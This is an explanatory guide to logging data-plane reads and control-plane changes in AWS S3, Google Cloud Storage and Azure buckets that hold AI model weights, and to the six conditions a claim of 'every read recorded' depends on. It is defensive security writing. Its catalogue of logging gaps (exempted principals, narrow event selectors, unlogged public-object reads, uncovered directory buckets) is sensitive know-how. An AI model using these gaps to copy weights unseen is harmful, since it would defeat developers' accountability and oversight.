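# Audit logging of configuration changes and object reads in cloud storage that holds model weights

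## How model weights are stored in the cloud and what gets logged

Audit logging means keeping a record of who did what to a computer system, and when. The three large cloud providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, automatically record changes to a customer's storage settings. They record who downloaded the stored files only after the customer turns on that kind of logging, usually at extra cost. Download records matter little for most files, but they can matter a great deal for the files that hold an advanced AI model, because anyone who downloads those files has the model, and the developer may later have to say whether anyone did.

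### What weights are and where they sit

A large language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers called weights. California's statute on frontier models (models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations), as published by CounselStack, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts. Training a model is expensive, but copying its weights costs almost nothing. Anyone with a copy and enough suitable hardware can run the model or train it further, and the developer cannot switch that copy off.

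A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. The trillion is a round number for illustration, since companies rarely publish the real counts. Training software usually splits a model of that size into perhaps a few hundred files of several gigabytes each, because a single file is awkward to write and slow to load.

Thousands of machines must be able to read the weight files at once, so the files are usually kept in object storage, a cloud service that stores files as "objects" and returns them in response to web requests. Objects sit in a named container, which Amazon and Google call a bucket. Microsoft's Azure calls it a container and places it inside a "storage account", though engineers often say "bucket" for all three. A program can request a whole object or, with a ranged read, only a range of bytes within it. Large files are mostly transferred through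 ranged reads, because several parallel connections are faster than one and because a machine that runs only a slice of the model needs only that slice. A single model download can therefore reach the storage service as thousands of separate requests.

OpenAI is one developer that works like this. According to Microsoft's account of their work together, OpenAI's training runs read their data from Azure Blob Storage (Azure's object storage) and write checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model, back to it. Every graphics processor in the cluster pauses while a checkpoint is written, so a lot of data reaches the storage service in a very short time. Microsoft's *Azure Storage innovations* (2025) also lists model deployment among the uses of Blob Storage and credits the service with letting OpenAI both train and serve its models. In the accompanying demonstration, a single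 storage account delivers more than 50 terabits per second to its readers. At that rate, the two-terabyte model above would leave the account in about a third of a second. These pages are promotional, so their superlatives call for some skepticism, but they are good evidence that weights are kept in object storage and frequently moved out of it.

Most reads of model weights come from training jobs, serving machines and researchers. Training jobs load the latest checkpoint when they restart after a hardware fault. Serving machines, which answer users' queries, load the weights when they start up, and operators start more of them when demand rises or a new version ships. Microsoft's *Beyond boundaries* describes this flow of model files through storage as spreading from training to everyday use. Researchers load weights to test a model, adapt it or study how it works internally.

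Each request runs under the credentials of a principal, which can be a user, a role or a service account (an identity for a program rather than a person). Most principals that read weights are programs, and they do so throughout the day. A thief with valid credentials performs the same operation as a serving machine starting up.

Developers can use private endpoints to make a storage account reachable only from chosen private networks. *Supercharging OpenAI Training* (Vallery, 2024), a set of slides from Microsoft engineers, describes these endpoints as critical for AI training because datasets and model weights are private. Logging of reads is configured separately.

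### Two operations on the same bucket

Cloud engineers distinguish control-plane operations, which create, configure or delete cloud resources, from data-plane operations, which act on the stored data. Microsoft's *Best practices for monitoring Azure Blob Storage* gives a request to create a storage account or change one of its properties as an example of a control-plane operation, and uploading or downloading a blob (Azure's word for an object) as an example of a data-plane operation.

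Suppose a developer keeps its weights in an Amazon S3 bucket, and three things happen there one morning. Amazon's names for the operations are in brackets.

| Time | What happens | Plane | Entry in the default log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | An administrator changes the access policy so that a second role may read the bucket (PutBucketPolicy) | Control | Yes |
| 10:05 | That role downloads a weight file (GetObject) | Data | None |
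| 10:40 | The administrator restores the old policy (PutBucketPolicy) | Control | Yes |

CloudTrail, the logging service of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, produces both entries. By default, it logs bucket-level calls such as PutBucketPolicy but not requests made to objects, and it lets users view the last 90 days of logged calls, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*. AWS calls logged control-plane operations "management events" and logged data-plane operations "data events."

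An investigator who reads this log the following week can tell who opened the bucket, to whom, and that it stayed open for forty minutes, but not what happened in that time. The entries would be identical whether the role copied one file, the whole model, or nothing. Even these entries exist only because somebody had to change the policy. If the second role had been allowed to read the bucket all along, as every training job and serving machine is, there would have been no change to record and the default log would be empty.

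Google Cloud and Azure both log configuration changes by default, but not object reads. Customers cannot turn off Google's Admin Activity log, while its Data Access log, which includes reads of stored objects, is disabled by default for Cloud Storage. Azure collects its activity log automatically but does not collect resource logs, which include blob reads, until the customer creates a setting for them.

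Azure records reads by default, but only as totals. Microsoft's *Azure Blob Storage monitoring data reference* lists metrics that Azure collects without any configuration, including the number of requests and the number of bytes that left the account. Customers can break these down by operation and type of authentication. The metrics can reveal unusual activity, but they do not identify the caller or the file. The byte count also includes traffic within Azure, so a stolen two-terabyte copy of the weights is counted together with the data that every serving machine loads at start-up.

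### Why reads go unlogged by default

These logs are off by default because of their volume, although only Google says so outright. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* says Data Access logs are off by default "because they can generate large volumes of data", except for BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. AWS's *Logging data events* describes data events as often high-volume and notes that they are off by default and cost extra, but doesn't connect these facts. Microsoft's guidance on monitoring Blob Storage gives no reason for the default, but warns that querying logs may be expensive for an account with a very large number of transactions.

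The explanation is believable given who performs each operation. People, or scripts that people run occasionally, change access policies, and a busy bucket might see a handful of changes in a month. Machines read objects, and a bucket that serves the pictures on a popular website may answer millions of requests a day. Its owner doesn't need a log entry for each one. The pricing follows the same logic. AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3* lists the first delivered copy of management events as free, while data events carry a fee on top of the cost of storing the logs.

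The default therefore suits customers who mainly fear that somebody will break or misconfigure something. The worst thing that can happen to model weights is that somebody reads them, which can be done without altering the files or changing any setting. AWS's own security guidance, *WKLD.07*, tells customers to go beyond the default and log data events for any bucket that holds sensitive or business-critical data, for detection and audit. A developer who keeps the default does not get those records, however valuable the bucket's contents.

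### Six conditions behind one claim

Once read logging is on, a request to read an object should leave a read record. The fields Microsoft documents for Azure include the time, the operation, the blob's address, the caller's network address, the authentication type and, for some authentication types, an identifier for the principal. They also include a status code. Microsoft's example is 206, the standard HTTP code for "partial content" and the normal response to a ranged read.

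Now suppose a developer states that it recorded every read of a model's weights. For that to be true, six things have to hold.

1. Read logging was on for the whole period. This fails if nobody turned it on, or if somebody turned it on late, and even the switch itself can be ragged: for one of Amazon's two kinds of read log, AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging* warns that some requests in the hour after a customer enables it may go unlogged.
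2. It covered every place where the weights were kept. A second bucket with an old checkpoint in it can escape, since Azure, according to Microsoft's *Diagnostic settings in Azure Monitor*, needs a separate setting for each resource, and no bucket's log extends to a copy on a serving machine's own disk.
3. No principal or operation was excluded. AWS lets customers filter data events by operation or by caller to save money, and a filter that drops a noisy serving role drops every read under that role's credentials, whoever is using them.
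4. Every record was delivered. Providers may offer only best-effort delivery, which means that they try to deliver every log entry but do not guarantee it, so a read can take place and its record never arrive.
5. The records were kept unaltered. The retention period (how long a log is kept before deletion) may run out before anyone thinks to look, or someone with rights over the log may delete or edit it.
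6. Each record identifies who read what. A request to Azure may carry an account key, a secret that several people can share, or a shared access signature, a token that works for whoever holds it, and in both cases, as Microsoft acknowledges, the log offers no way to audit individual identities.

Some failures to log every request are much more serious than others. AWS describes its best-effort server access logs as "not meant to be a complete accounting of all requests", and adds that a customer's usage reports may include requests for which no log record was ever delivered. Anyone who relies on those logs alone therefore can't claim that every request is logged. But AWS also describes lost records as rare, and a full copy of a large model takes thousands of ranged reads. If one record in a thousand went missing at random, an investigator would still find nearly all of the reads. To hide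 a whole copy, the records would have to be lost in a block, for example during an hour-long outage.

A gap in log coverage loses many records at once, unlike an occasional dropped line. If the log didn't cover the second bucket, it is missing all of the thousands of reads there, and nothing in it shows that they happened. The same is true of reads by an excluded role, or reads during a month when logging was off. A developer with limited time should probably work on these gaps before dealing with occasional dropped lines.

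A log that somebody has edited can still look complete, and cloud providers offer only partial remedies for tampering. CloudTrail supports integrity validation, which uses digital signatures or hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file's contents) to show whether a log file has changed since delivery. AWS lists no equivalent for server access logs. Microsoft suggests sending logs to immutable storage, where a policy prevents modification. Customers have to set up this storage themselves, and they also have to turn on logging of reads.

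Identity is the condition most likely to remain unmet when all the others are satisfied. Each log record identifies a principal, which for weights is usually a program rather than a person. If forty researchers launch jobs under one service account, the log attributes all their reads to that account. Linking a read to a person then requires other records, such as who launched which job, and those records must also have been kept. For shared access signatures on Azure, Microsoft notes that the log keeps a hash of each token's signature, so a developer who kept a list of which token went to whom can match the two. Without that list, the hash only distinguishes one token from another.

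If a developer keeps the default settings, there are no read records to deliver, protect or attribute, so the claim fails at its first condition. Turning the log on later captures only reads made after that point. The developer could still truthfully say that its logs contain no sign that anyone copied the weights, but that would be true even if someone had.

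## Amazon S3: CloudTrail data events and server access logs

Customers can log downloads from Amazon S3 in two ways. CloudTrail, which produces the default log, can also record downloads as data events. S3 itself can write server access logs, which cost less but come with weaker assurances. AWS recommends CloudTrail for logging actions on both buckets and objects.

### What CloudTrail records without any set-up

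AWS calls the default 90-day log of bucket-level calls the Event history. According to AWS's *How CloudTrail works*, it is free to view and immutable, but it covers only one Region (a cluster of AWS data centers in one part of the world) at a time. To keep entries longer, customers have to create a trail, a configuration that delivers events to a bucket they choose.

The Event history leaves out GetObject and other object calls even after a customer has turned on data events. AWS tells customers to query the delivered logs for those calls instead. An administrator who finds no downloads in the Event history therefore can't conclude that none occurred.

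Encryption can leave an indirect record of reads. By default, S3 encrypts new objects with keys that it manages itself. If a customer instead chooses a key in AWS's Key Management Service, reading an object involves a decryption request to that service, and CloudTrail logs the request. *A Guide to S3 Logging* (ramimac.me, 2023), an independent practitioner's guide, suggests these entries as an alternative to data events. They are a less complete record of reads, particularly if the customer lets S3 reuse a bucket-level key, because one decryption request may then cover many reads.

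### Turning on data events

Data events need a trail. To set one up in the AWS console, a customer has to decide:

1. Where the log files go. The customer names an existing bucket or creates a new one.
2. Which resource types the trail covers. CloudTrail records data events only for types that the customer has explicitly added.
3. Which events of each type to keep. The customer picks a ready-made template or writes an event selector, which is a set of filter conditions.

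The log bucket should be separate from the buckets that the trail monitors. If a trail monitors its own log bucket, each log file delivery counts as an upload and produces another event, which goes into the next log file. If the trail covers every bucket in an account, AWS suggests sending the logs to a bucket in another account.

Trails created in the console cover all Regions enabled in the account, but trails created from the command line cover a single Region by default. Choosing "all S3 buckets" on a single-Region trail leaves out buckets in other Regions. Companies with many AWS accounts can create an organization trail that covers all of them. Member accounts can see this trail but cannot change or delete it, so a research team with full control of its own account can't turn off the logging.

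Resource types are easier to get wrong, because S3 has several. The type that the console calls "S3" covers objects in general purpose buckets. Directory buckets, which belong to a fast storage class called S3 Express One Zone, are a separate type. So are access points, which are named entrances to a bucket with their own access rules. A trail set to log "all current and future S3 buckets" can therefore miss a directory bucket, where a developer might well keep checkpoints for speed. Basic event selectors, the older kind, cannot cover directory buckets, as AWS notes in its command-line reference. Advanced event selectors have covered them only since July 2024, according to AWS's *Document history*. A developer that uses directory buckets or access points should add those types to the trail, then download a test file by each route and check that a record arrives.

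The templates also differ in which events they record. "Log all events" and "Log only read events" both include downloads, but "Log only write events" does not. "Log only AWS Management Console events" records only what people do in AWS's web interface. Training jobs and serving machines don't use that interface, so this template would miss nearly all reads of model weights.

### What a selector keeps

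Suppose a developer keeps its weights in a bucket called `example-weights` and has a program that regularly scans the files. The selector below combines conditions from the samples in AWS's *Filtering data events by using advanced event selectors*.

| Field | Condition | What the condition drops |
|---|---|---|
| `eventCategory` | equals `Data` | Management events |
| `resources.type` | equals `AWS::S3::Object` | Directory buckets, access points and all other types |
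| `resources.ARN` (the object's address) | starts with `arn:aws:s3:::example-weights/` | Objects in other buckets |
| `readOnly` | equals `true` | Uploads, deletions and other changes |
| `eventName` | equals `GetObject` | Other read calls, such as HeadObject |
| `userIdentity.arn` (the caller) | does not start with the address of the scanner's role | Everything done under that role |

CloudTrail keeps an event only if it satisfies every row. To satisfy a row with several values, an event must match at least one of them if the row includes those values, or none of them if the row excludes them.

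Only the category and resource type are required. Each further row lowers the bill but removes some evidence. Dropping HeadObject does little harm, because that call returns an object's description without its contents, and AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 2* cites it as a high-volume, low-value event. The `readOnly` and `eventName` rows do more harm. S3 can copy an object directly into another bucket through a call named CopyObject, and this selector would drop the record. The scanner reads every weight file, so a developer that excludes it cannot claim to have recorded every read. For a bucket of weights, it's probably best to stop after the address row and pay for the extra records.

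AWS's suggestions for event selectors mostly aim to save money. *Amazon CloudTrail adds new advanced event selectors for data event logging* proposes excluding a role that a monitoring service uses for frequent calls. When it launched advanced selectors, AWS (2020) gave the example of logging only DeleteObject to catch destructive actions at low cost. A developer who followed that example would enable data events and pay for them every month but have no record of any download. A statement that data events are enabled is therefore weak assurance that downloads are logged unless the selector is also provided.

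### The record of one download

In the earlier example, the default log did not record a role's download of a weight file at 10:05. With data events on, CloudTrail would have produced a record for each request in that download. The table shows what one such record might contain. The values are invented, and the fields follow AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*.

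| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `eventTime` | 2026-05-15, 10:05:07 UTC | When the request finished, by the clock of the AWS machine that handled it |
| `userIdentity` | Role `research-reader`, session `job-4471` | The principal, with its account and access key |
| `eventName` | `GetObject` | The operation |
| `requestParameters` | Bucket `example-weights`, key `run-12/part-0113` | The object, and any other parameters of the request |
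| `sourceIPAddress` | 192.0.2.10 | The network address of the caller |
| `userAgent` | `aws-cli` | The software that made the request |
| `additionalEventData` | `bytesTransferredOut`: 67,108,864 | The amount of data sent, here 64 mebibytes |
| `errorCode` | Absent | Why the request failed, if it did |
| `requestID` and `eventID` | Two long identifiers | S3's label for the request and CloudTrail's label for the record |

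The byte count is useful because clients usually download large files from S3 in pieces. If each request fetched 64 mebibytes, a five-gigabyte file would take 75 requests and produce 75 records, and no single record would show that the caller got the whole file. AWS publishes a sample query that adds up the bytes for each user and bucket, and an investigator can compare the total with the size of the file. A total well short of the file size rules out a full copy, as long as no records are missing. A matching total suggests a full copy, but a program that kept retrying the same piece could also reach it.

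CloudTrail data events may not always include the number of bytes transferred. AWS's post lists this among the details that data events do not capture, then adds that it "might be available" for some operations, including GetObject. A developer who plans to rely on this field should check that its logs contain it before an incident.

The way CloudTrail orders and files events can mislead an investigator who is counting records. Each event stands for a single request, but the events in a log file are in no particular order, according to AWS's *CloudTrail log file entries for Amazon S3 and S3 on Outposts*. CloudTrail also files logs by day, and the record of a download shortly before midnight UTC can end up in the next day's folder, so AWS advises searching both days.

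### Aggregated events

Thousands of data events can arrive each minute, which makes them slow and expensive to search. AWS (2025) has added aggregated events, which condense data events into five-minute summaries. Three templates group the event counts by operation, resource or principal.

According to AWS's *Aggregating data events*, customers have to turn on data events before they can turn on aggregation, and the individual records stay available alongside the summaries. CloudTrail places the summaries in a separate folder of the same log bucket. AWS charges for aggregation by the number of data events it analyzes.

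Summaries alone couldn't support a claim about every read. They give the number of calls to each resource and by each caller, but not the number each caller made to each resource. In a sample from AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for aggregated events*, 30 calls took place in five minutes. One resource received 20 of them and another received 10, while one caller made 20 and another made 10. The first caller could have made all 20 of its calls to the busier resource, or it could have made 10 to each while the second caller used only the busier one. The summary would be identical in both cases. AWS's S3 samples also count calls by bucket, so they would not identify the weight file.

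AWS shows customers how to reduce log volume by forwarding only management events and aggregated events to an outside analysis system, without the individual data events. This is sensible for day-to-day monitoring, but it could cause trouble if a company deletes its original log files after a few months and keeps the analysis system's data for years, because the company would then have only totals for older reads.

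Alongside aggregation, AWS extended CloudTrail Insights, which looks for unusual activity, to data events. AWS says in the launch post that Insights measures the call rate only for writes and counts reads only when they return errors, but says in its CloudTrail FAQ that Insights can help identify a rise in bucket reads. A developer who wants an alert for bulk downloads should therefore test whether Insights provides one, or build an alert from the individual records.

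### How server access logs compare

Customers turn on server access logging separately for each bucket. S3 then records the requests made to that bucket and delivers the records to a log bucket or to CloudWatch Logs, AWS's service for storing and searching logs.

| | CloudTrail data events | Server access logs |
|---|---|---|
| Usual delivery time | About 5 minutes | Within a few hours |
| AWS's statement on delivery | Designed to deliver each event at least once | Best effort, completeness not guaranteed |
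| Integrity validation | Available | Not available |
| Requests with invalid credentials | Omitted | Recorded |
| Object size and time taken | No dedicated fields | Recorded |
| Who can receive records | Bucket owner and requester | Bucket owner |
| Cost | A fee per event ($0.10 per 100,000), plus storage | Storage only, if delivered to a bucket |

AWS's current page on server access logging describes delivery to CloudWatch Logs and, for some destinations, delivery across accounts. AWS's comparison of server access logs with CloudTrail also lists forwarding to other systems and delivery to another account as unsupported for server access logs, which looks out of date.

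The main advantage of server access logs is their price. The ramimac.me guide recommends them for every bucket that isn't public, to keep in case of an incident, and reserves data events for buckets with reasonable traffic where the owner needs to detect unwanted reads or writes. This advice suits most buckets but is hard to apply to a bucket of weights, where traffic may be heavy and an unauthorized read would be very serious. A developer could run both logs, match their records by S3 request ID, and investigate any read that appears in only one. A read would then go unnoticed only if it were missing from both logs.

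CloudTrail's integrity validation uses signed SHA-256 hashes of the log files, and AWS's *Logging and Events* describes undetected tampering as "computationally infeasible". But validation cannot restore a deleted file, and it checks only what CloudTrail delivered, so a log would still pass if a selector had excluded every read.

### Requests that CloudTrail omits

According to AWS, CloudTrail delivers no record of a request if the caller's credentials are invalid or if S3 answers with a redirect to another address. A request through a private network endpoint (a route into AWS that avoids the public internet) appears in neither CloudTrail's data events nor the server access logs if the endpoint's policy denies it or if it fails before AWS has evaluated the policy.

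None of the omitted requests returned data. Someone with invalid credentials gets an error message, and a program that follows a redirect has to send a new request to the correct address, and CloudTrail logs that request as usual. The omissions therefore do not weaken a claim to have recorded every read of the weights.

CloudTrail data events omit some failed requests, which weakens a claim that nobody tried to read the weights. They do include requests from callers who have valid credentials but lack permission, and requests from anonymous users. Server access logs also record attempts with invalid credentials. To log denials at a private endpoint, the endpoint's owner can turn on network activity events, another category of CloudTrail event that costs extra.

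### Whether AWS promises complete delivery

AWS plainly disclaims completeness for server access logs. Its statements about CloudTrail are scattered across several documents, and they don't quite line up.

AWS's most reassuring statement about delivery is in the FAQ, which describes CloudTrail as "designed to support at least one delivery of subscribed events". This means CloudTrail is designed to risk sending a record twice rather than miss it. Duplicates share an event ID, so an investigator can remove them before counting. However, the statement describes a design goal and doesn't guarantee that every event is delivered.

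Other documents describe CloudTrail delivery more cautiously. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* gives an average delivery time of about five minutes but does not guarantee it. Tracebit, a security company that measured the delay, also notes that no service level agreement covers it. AWS's 2026 post on S3 audit logging describes CloudTrail logs as delivered on a best-effort basis, the phrase AWS also uses for server access logs. This description appears in a tip about late records, so it may refer only to timing.

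CloudTrail's record format provides the clearest evidence that events can go missing. When a record arrives late or needs a correction, CloudTrail adds an `addendum` field that gives the reason. One possible reason is `SERVICE_OUTAGE`, which AWS defines as an outage during which a service could not log events to CloudTrail, and which it calls "exceptionally rare". Investigators can search for these addenda to find periods when logging was disrupted, although this search cannot detect records that never arrived.

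AWS publishes service level agreements for its paid services. It generally expresses these as a monthly uptime percentage and credits the customer's bill if the service falls short. A credit would be little use to a developer who needs a record of the reads in a particular hour.

AWS does not promise complete delivery of CloudTrail data events in any of these documents. It does make a stronger statement about them than about server access logs, and the ramimac.me guide, which makes the same comparison, describes their delivery as reliable. A developer could reasonably say that it logged all reads through CloudTrail and found no sign of a gap, but it could not cite AWS as guaranteeing that no events were missing.

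Mistakes by the customer are probably a greater danger than events lost inside AWS. For example, CloudTrail can't deliver logs if the access policy on the log bucket is wrong. It keeps trying for 30 days, so a fault noticed within a week should only delay the logs, but one that goes unnoticed for months could leave a long gap in them. To catch such faults, a developer could have CloudTrail send a notification for each log file it delivers and set an alarm for when the notifications stop.

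### Reads from another account

Developers sometimes let outsiders read their weights, such as a company that serves the model or an institute that tests it. CloudTrail can send records of object calls to both the requester and the bucket owner, so if a testing institute uses its own AWS account to download a file from a developer's bucket, both can receive a record. Each needs its own trail with data events turned on, and AWS charges each for its own copy. The two copies have different event IDs but the same `sharedEventID`, so the developer and the institute can match their records.

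CloudTrail sends the record of an object read only to the account that made the request and the account that owns the bucket, even if other accounts have permission to read the bucket. In AWS's example, a user called Mary downloads an object from a bucket that belongs to another account. Mary and the bucket's owner both get a record, but Bob does not, although he also has access to the bucket and has set his trail to log it.

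Under this arrangement, a developer who owns the bucket gets a record of the institute's reads even if the institute logs nothing. But if the developer stores weights in a partner's bucket, the developer's trail records only the reads made from its own account. Reads by the partner's staff and machines go to the partner's trail, and if the partner never turned on data events, there is no CloudTrail record of them.

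AWS's documents differ slightly on which owner receives the records. The general CloudTrail guide refers to the account that owns the object. In the S3 guide, when the bucket and the object have separate owners, the records go to the bucket owner and the requester. A developer who uploads weights to a partner's bucket therefore shouldn't assume that owning the files is enough to get the logs, and may need the partner to agree to share them.

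Server access logs go only to the bucket owner. If the developer used only these logs, the institute would have no copy from AWS to check against the developer's account of what it had downloaded.

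## Google Cloud Storage: Data Access audit logs

Google Cloud customers turn on read logging for a whole project, Google Cloud's unit for grouping resources. The log then covers every bucket in the project, including any created later. This makes an overlooked bucket less likely than on Amazon S3, where a trail can miss a whole type of bucket. Gaps on Google Cloud are more likely to come from exempted accounts or from filters that dropped the entries.

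### Which log is always on

Google Cloud's Data Access log, which includes reads, is off by default for Cloud Storage. The Admin Activity log, which records configuration changes, is always on. Customers can't filter entries out of it, and disabling the Cloud Logging API, the interface that programs use to reach the logging service, doesn't stop it.

The Data Access log has three subtypes, which customers can turn on separately. The examples below come from Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage*.

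| Type | What it covers | Example | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADMIN_WRITE (Admin Activity log) | Changes to configuration | Setting a bucket's access policy | Always on |
| ADMIN_READ (Data Access log) | Reads of configuration | Viewing a bucket's access policy | Off |
| DATA_READ (Data Access log) | Reads of stored data | Downloading an object | Off |
| DATA_WRITE (Data Access log) | Changes to stored data | Uploading or deleting an object | Off |

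Any claim about whether someone read the weights depends on DATA_READ logs. These logs also record when someone lists the objects in a bucket or reads an object's metadata, such as its size and creation time, without reading its contents. ADMIN_READ logs are less important, but they can help an investigator find out who looked at a bucket's permissions before an incident.

The Admin Activity log records changes to an object's access control list, which names the people who may read the file, but not a list set during upload. An investigator who relies on this default log could therefore miss a weights file that was open to an outsider from the start. Buckets with "uniform bucket-level access" avoid this problem because they ignore such lists. Organizations created since January 2024 require that setting on new buckets unless an administrator opts out, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage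 release notes*.

### Turning on DATA_READ

The setting for Data Access logs sits in the project's IAM policy, the document that specifies who may do what in the project. (IAM stands for Identity and Access Management.) An administrator can tick a box in Google's web console or add these lines to the policy:

```yaml
auditConfigs:
- service: storage.googleapis.com
  auditLogConfigs:
  - logType: DATA_READ
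```

`storage.googleapis.com` is Google's name for Cloud Storage. DATA_WRITE and ADMIN_READ stay off because the list omits them, unless a broader setting turns them on.

To make the change from the command line, an administrator downloads the current policy, edits the file and uploads it again. According to Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs*, leaving the `auditConfigs` section out of the edited file has no effect on logging, but including an empty one turns off the project's own Data Access settings. Leaving out the `bindings` section, which lists who has access to the project, is worse because everyone then loses that access.

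Even after Data Access logging is turned on, a reviewer needs Google's Private Logs Viewer role to see the entries in their default location. The Logs Viewer role gives access to the Admin Activity log but not to these entries, and the Editor role doesn't give access to them either. A reviewer without the Private Logs Viewer role can get an empty search result even if someone has read the weights.

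### How settings combine

Companies can group projects into folders, and folders into an organization. An administrator can configure Data Access logs at each level, and Google Cloud applies the union of the settings. Suppose a developer has the following configuration for Cloud Storage:

| Level | Log types turned on | Accounts exempted from DATA_READ |
|---|---|---|
| Organization | DATA_READ | `backup` |
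| Folder | None | None |
| Project | DATA_READ and DATA_WRITE | `model-loader` |
| Combined result | DATA_READ and DATA_WRITE | `backup` and `model-loader` |

The organization has turned on DATA_READ, so the project's administrator can't turn it off. The administrator also can't cancel the exemption for `backup`, but can add exemptions, as happened here with `model-loader`. An organization-wide setting therefore keeps read logging on but doesn't ensure that it covers every account. Amazon's organization trails are stricter, since member accounts can't change them.

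Anyone checking this configuration needs to see the policy at all three levels. The project's own policy wouldn't list the exemption for `backup`, and the organization's policy wouldn't list the one for `model-loader`.

### Exemptions and exclusion filters

Google Cloud creates no Data Access log entries of a given type for a principal exempted from that type. It suggests exempting internal testing accounts, and its sample configuration exempts the default account for a project's virtual machines from one type of entry for Cloud SQL, a database service. The same exemption for DATA_READ on Cloud Storage could seriously undermine a claim about who has read the weights. If the serving machines run under that account, the log would omit their reads, including any by an intruder who had taken over one of the machines.

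Exemptions from logging are easy to check for. Tenable's *Ensure That Cloud Audit Logging Is Configured Properly*, a configuration check from a security company, tells administrators to allow none. This seems right for a project that holds model weights, even though the busiest accounts cost the most to log.

Exclusion filters apply after Google Cloud creates an entry, when routing rules called sinks determine where it goes. By default, Data Access entries go to `_Default`, a log bucket inside the logging service, not a Cloud Storage bucket. Customers can edit the sink that feeds `_Default` to drop some or all of these entries. Google Cloud suggests doing this if Data Access logs push a project over its free allotment. Admin Activity entries go to a log bucket named `_Required`, and customers can't change its sink.

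Reads by an exempted principal are never logged, so an investigator has a better chance of recovering log entries that a filter dropped. Because each sink works separately, another sink may have sent copies of those entries to a company-wide archive.

Exemptions are listed in the IAM policy, and filters are in the sink's configuration. A reviewer who saw only the policy might find DATA_READ turned on with no exemptions and conclude that the developer had a full log, even if a filter was discarding every entry. A developer should therefore show both the policy and the sink's configuration to support a claim about reads.

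### Reads with no entry or an incomplete one

Google Cloud writes no audit entries for access to public objects, even if DATA_READ is on. Public objects include those that anyone on the internet can read and those open to "all authenticated users" (anyone signed in to a Google account). Google Cloud says the omission protects the identities of end users, which makes sense for a public website but not for weights. If an administrator made a bucket of weights public by mistake, the Admin Activity log would record when public access began and ended, but the Data Access log would not record who downloaded the files in between.

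Google offers some protection against this mistake. Buckets created in its web console since September 2022 have "public access prevention" on by default, though the creator can turn it off. Developers who store model weights in a bucket should leave it on.

According to the Cloud Storage guide, if a signed-in user downloads an object in a browser outside Google's console, Google Cloud removes the user's email address and network address from the log entry, so the entry doesn't identify the caller. Google's general overview of audit logs says that the caller's email address is never redacted when access succeeds, but the Cloud Storage guide is more specific and is probably correct.

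A redacted entry still proves that a read took place, so it weakens a claim to know who made every read, but not a claim that every read was recorded. Google Cloud announced in October 2024 that Data Access logs were "now compatible with all authenticated browser downloads", which suggests that some earlier downloads were not logged at all.

The caller's network address can also be missing for reads from inside Google Cloud. If a virtual machine without an external address reads an object, the entry gives the machine's internal address only if the machine belongs to the same project or organization as the object. Otherwise, the entry contains the placeholder `gce-internal-ip`. Reviewers can search for this placeholder because it indicates a machine outside the developer's organization.

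Data Access audit logs give a developer less information about failed attempts to read its weights than about successful reads, especially for attempts before June 2025. Until then, Cloud Storage logged errors in only a limited set of cases. Google has since expanded the coverage and added fuller error messages. When a caller lacks permission, the entry may still omit the caller's email address unless the caller is a service account.

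### What usage logs add

Cloud Storage also has an older kind of log, called usage logs, which customers turn on for each bucket. The service writes them hourly, typically 15 minutes after the hour ends, to another bucket that the customer names. Google Cloud's *Usage logs & storage logs* recommends audit logs in most cases, which arrive within seconds and are easier to work with. But usage logs record some information that audit logs omit.

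| | Data Access audit logs | Usage logs |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All buckets in a project | One bucket |
| Reads of public objects | Omitted | Recorded |
| The caller's account | Recorded, with the exceptions above | No field |
| Network address | Recorded, with the exceptions above | Recorded |
| Size of the response | No dedicated field | Recorded |
| Full web address of the request | No dedicated field | Recorded |

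The response size in usage logs is probably the most useful addition for weights, because it serves the same purpose as the byte count in CloudTrail records. An investigator would match the byte counts in usage logs to the caller's account in audit logs by time, object and network address. This should work for an unusual read when traffic is low, but it may be hard to tell which usage record belongs to which audit entry when hundreds of serving machines load the same file at once.

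Enabling usage logs alongside Data Access audit logs adds a little noise, because the audit logs also record Cloud Storage writing usage logs to their bucket. These entries omit the caller's identity, so a reviewer could mistake them for an intruder's activity.

### One event name for several kinds of read

In March 2023, the security company Mitiga criticized Google's read records. Marinov (2023), in *Security Advisory*, reported that Cloud Storage used a single event for reading a file, downloading it, copying it to an external server and reading its metadata. Help Net Security's *Google Cloud Platform allows data exfiltration without a (forensic) trace* gives the event's name as `objects.get`. Mitiga showed five kinds of access that looked alike in the log and concluded that customers could not tell whether a thief had taken anything, or what.

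A reviewer reconstructing a theft can't tell from the event name alone whether the caller fetched a five-gigabyte weight file or only checked its size. If a compromised account has 300 such entries, one for each file in a model, the thief may have copied the whole model or only learned its file sizes.

Part of the criticism is that the logs don't distinguish reading a file from downloading it, but no storage service could do this. The service sends the file's bytes in both cases and can't detect whether the recipient saves them. It could, however, log whether it sent the file's contents or only its metadata.

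Mitiga's contrast between Google's and Amazon's logs is also weaker than its advisory suggests. According to the advisory, Amazon's logs use a separate name for each kind of event, but its own Amazon examples list viewing metadata, downloading and reading under GetObject. Only copying has a different name, CopyObject. The examples omit Amazon's HeadObject call.

Google accepted part of the criticism. Its security team told Mitiga that the logging "can be improved upon for forensics analysis" when data moves between organizations, but said that it did not consider the issue a vulnerability. Working with Google, Mitiga compiled a list of measures for customers:

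- Use VPC Service Controls, which put a boundary around a customer's cloud services and restrict communication across it.
- Use organization restriction headers, which limit requests from a company's network to resources owned by approved organizations.
- If neither is in place, look for unusual times, accounts, network addresses or volumes among the read and list events.
- Reduce the number of accounts that can read or transfer the data.

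The first two measures can stop a copy from leaving, which is better than recording it clearly. VPC Service Controls also leave evidence, because Google Cloud writes an entry to a Policy Denied log when it denies a request that breaks a security policy. This log is on by default. None of these measures makes the record of a read more specific.

### What has changed since Mitiga's advisory

Google has changed its audit logs several times since the advisory, but doesn't appear to have separated metadata reads from content reads. The release notes up to August 2026 list custom audit headers, the change to browser downloads and the wider logging of errors, but no new event name for either kind of read. Google's current documentation still puts both operations under DATA_READ.

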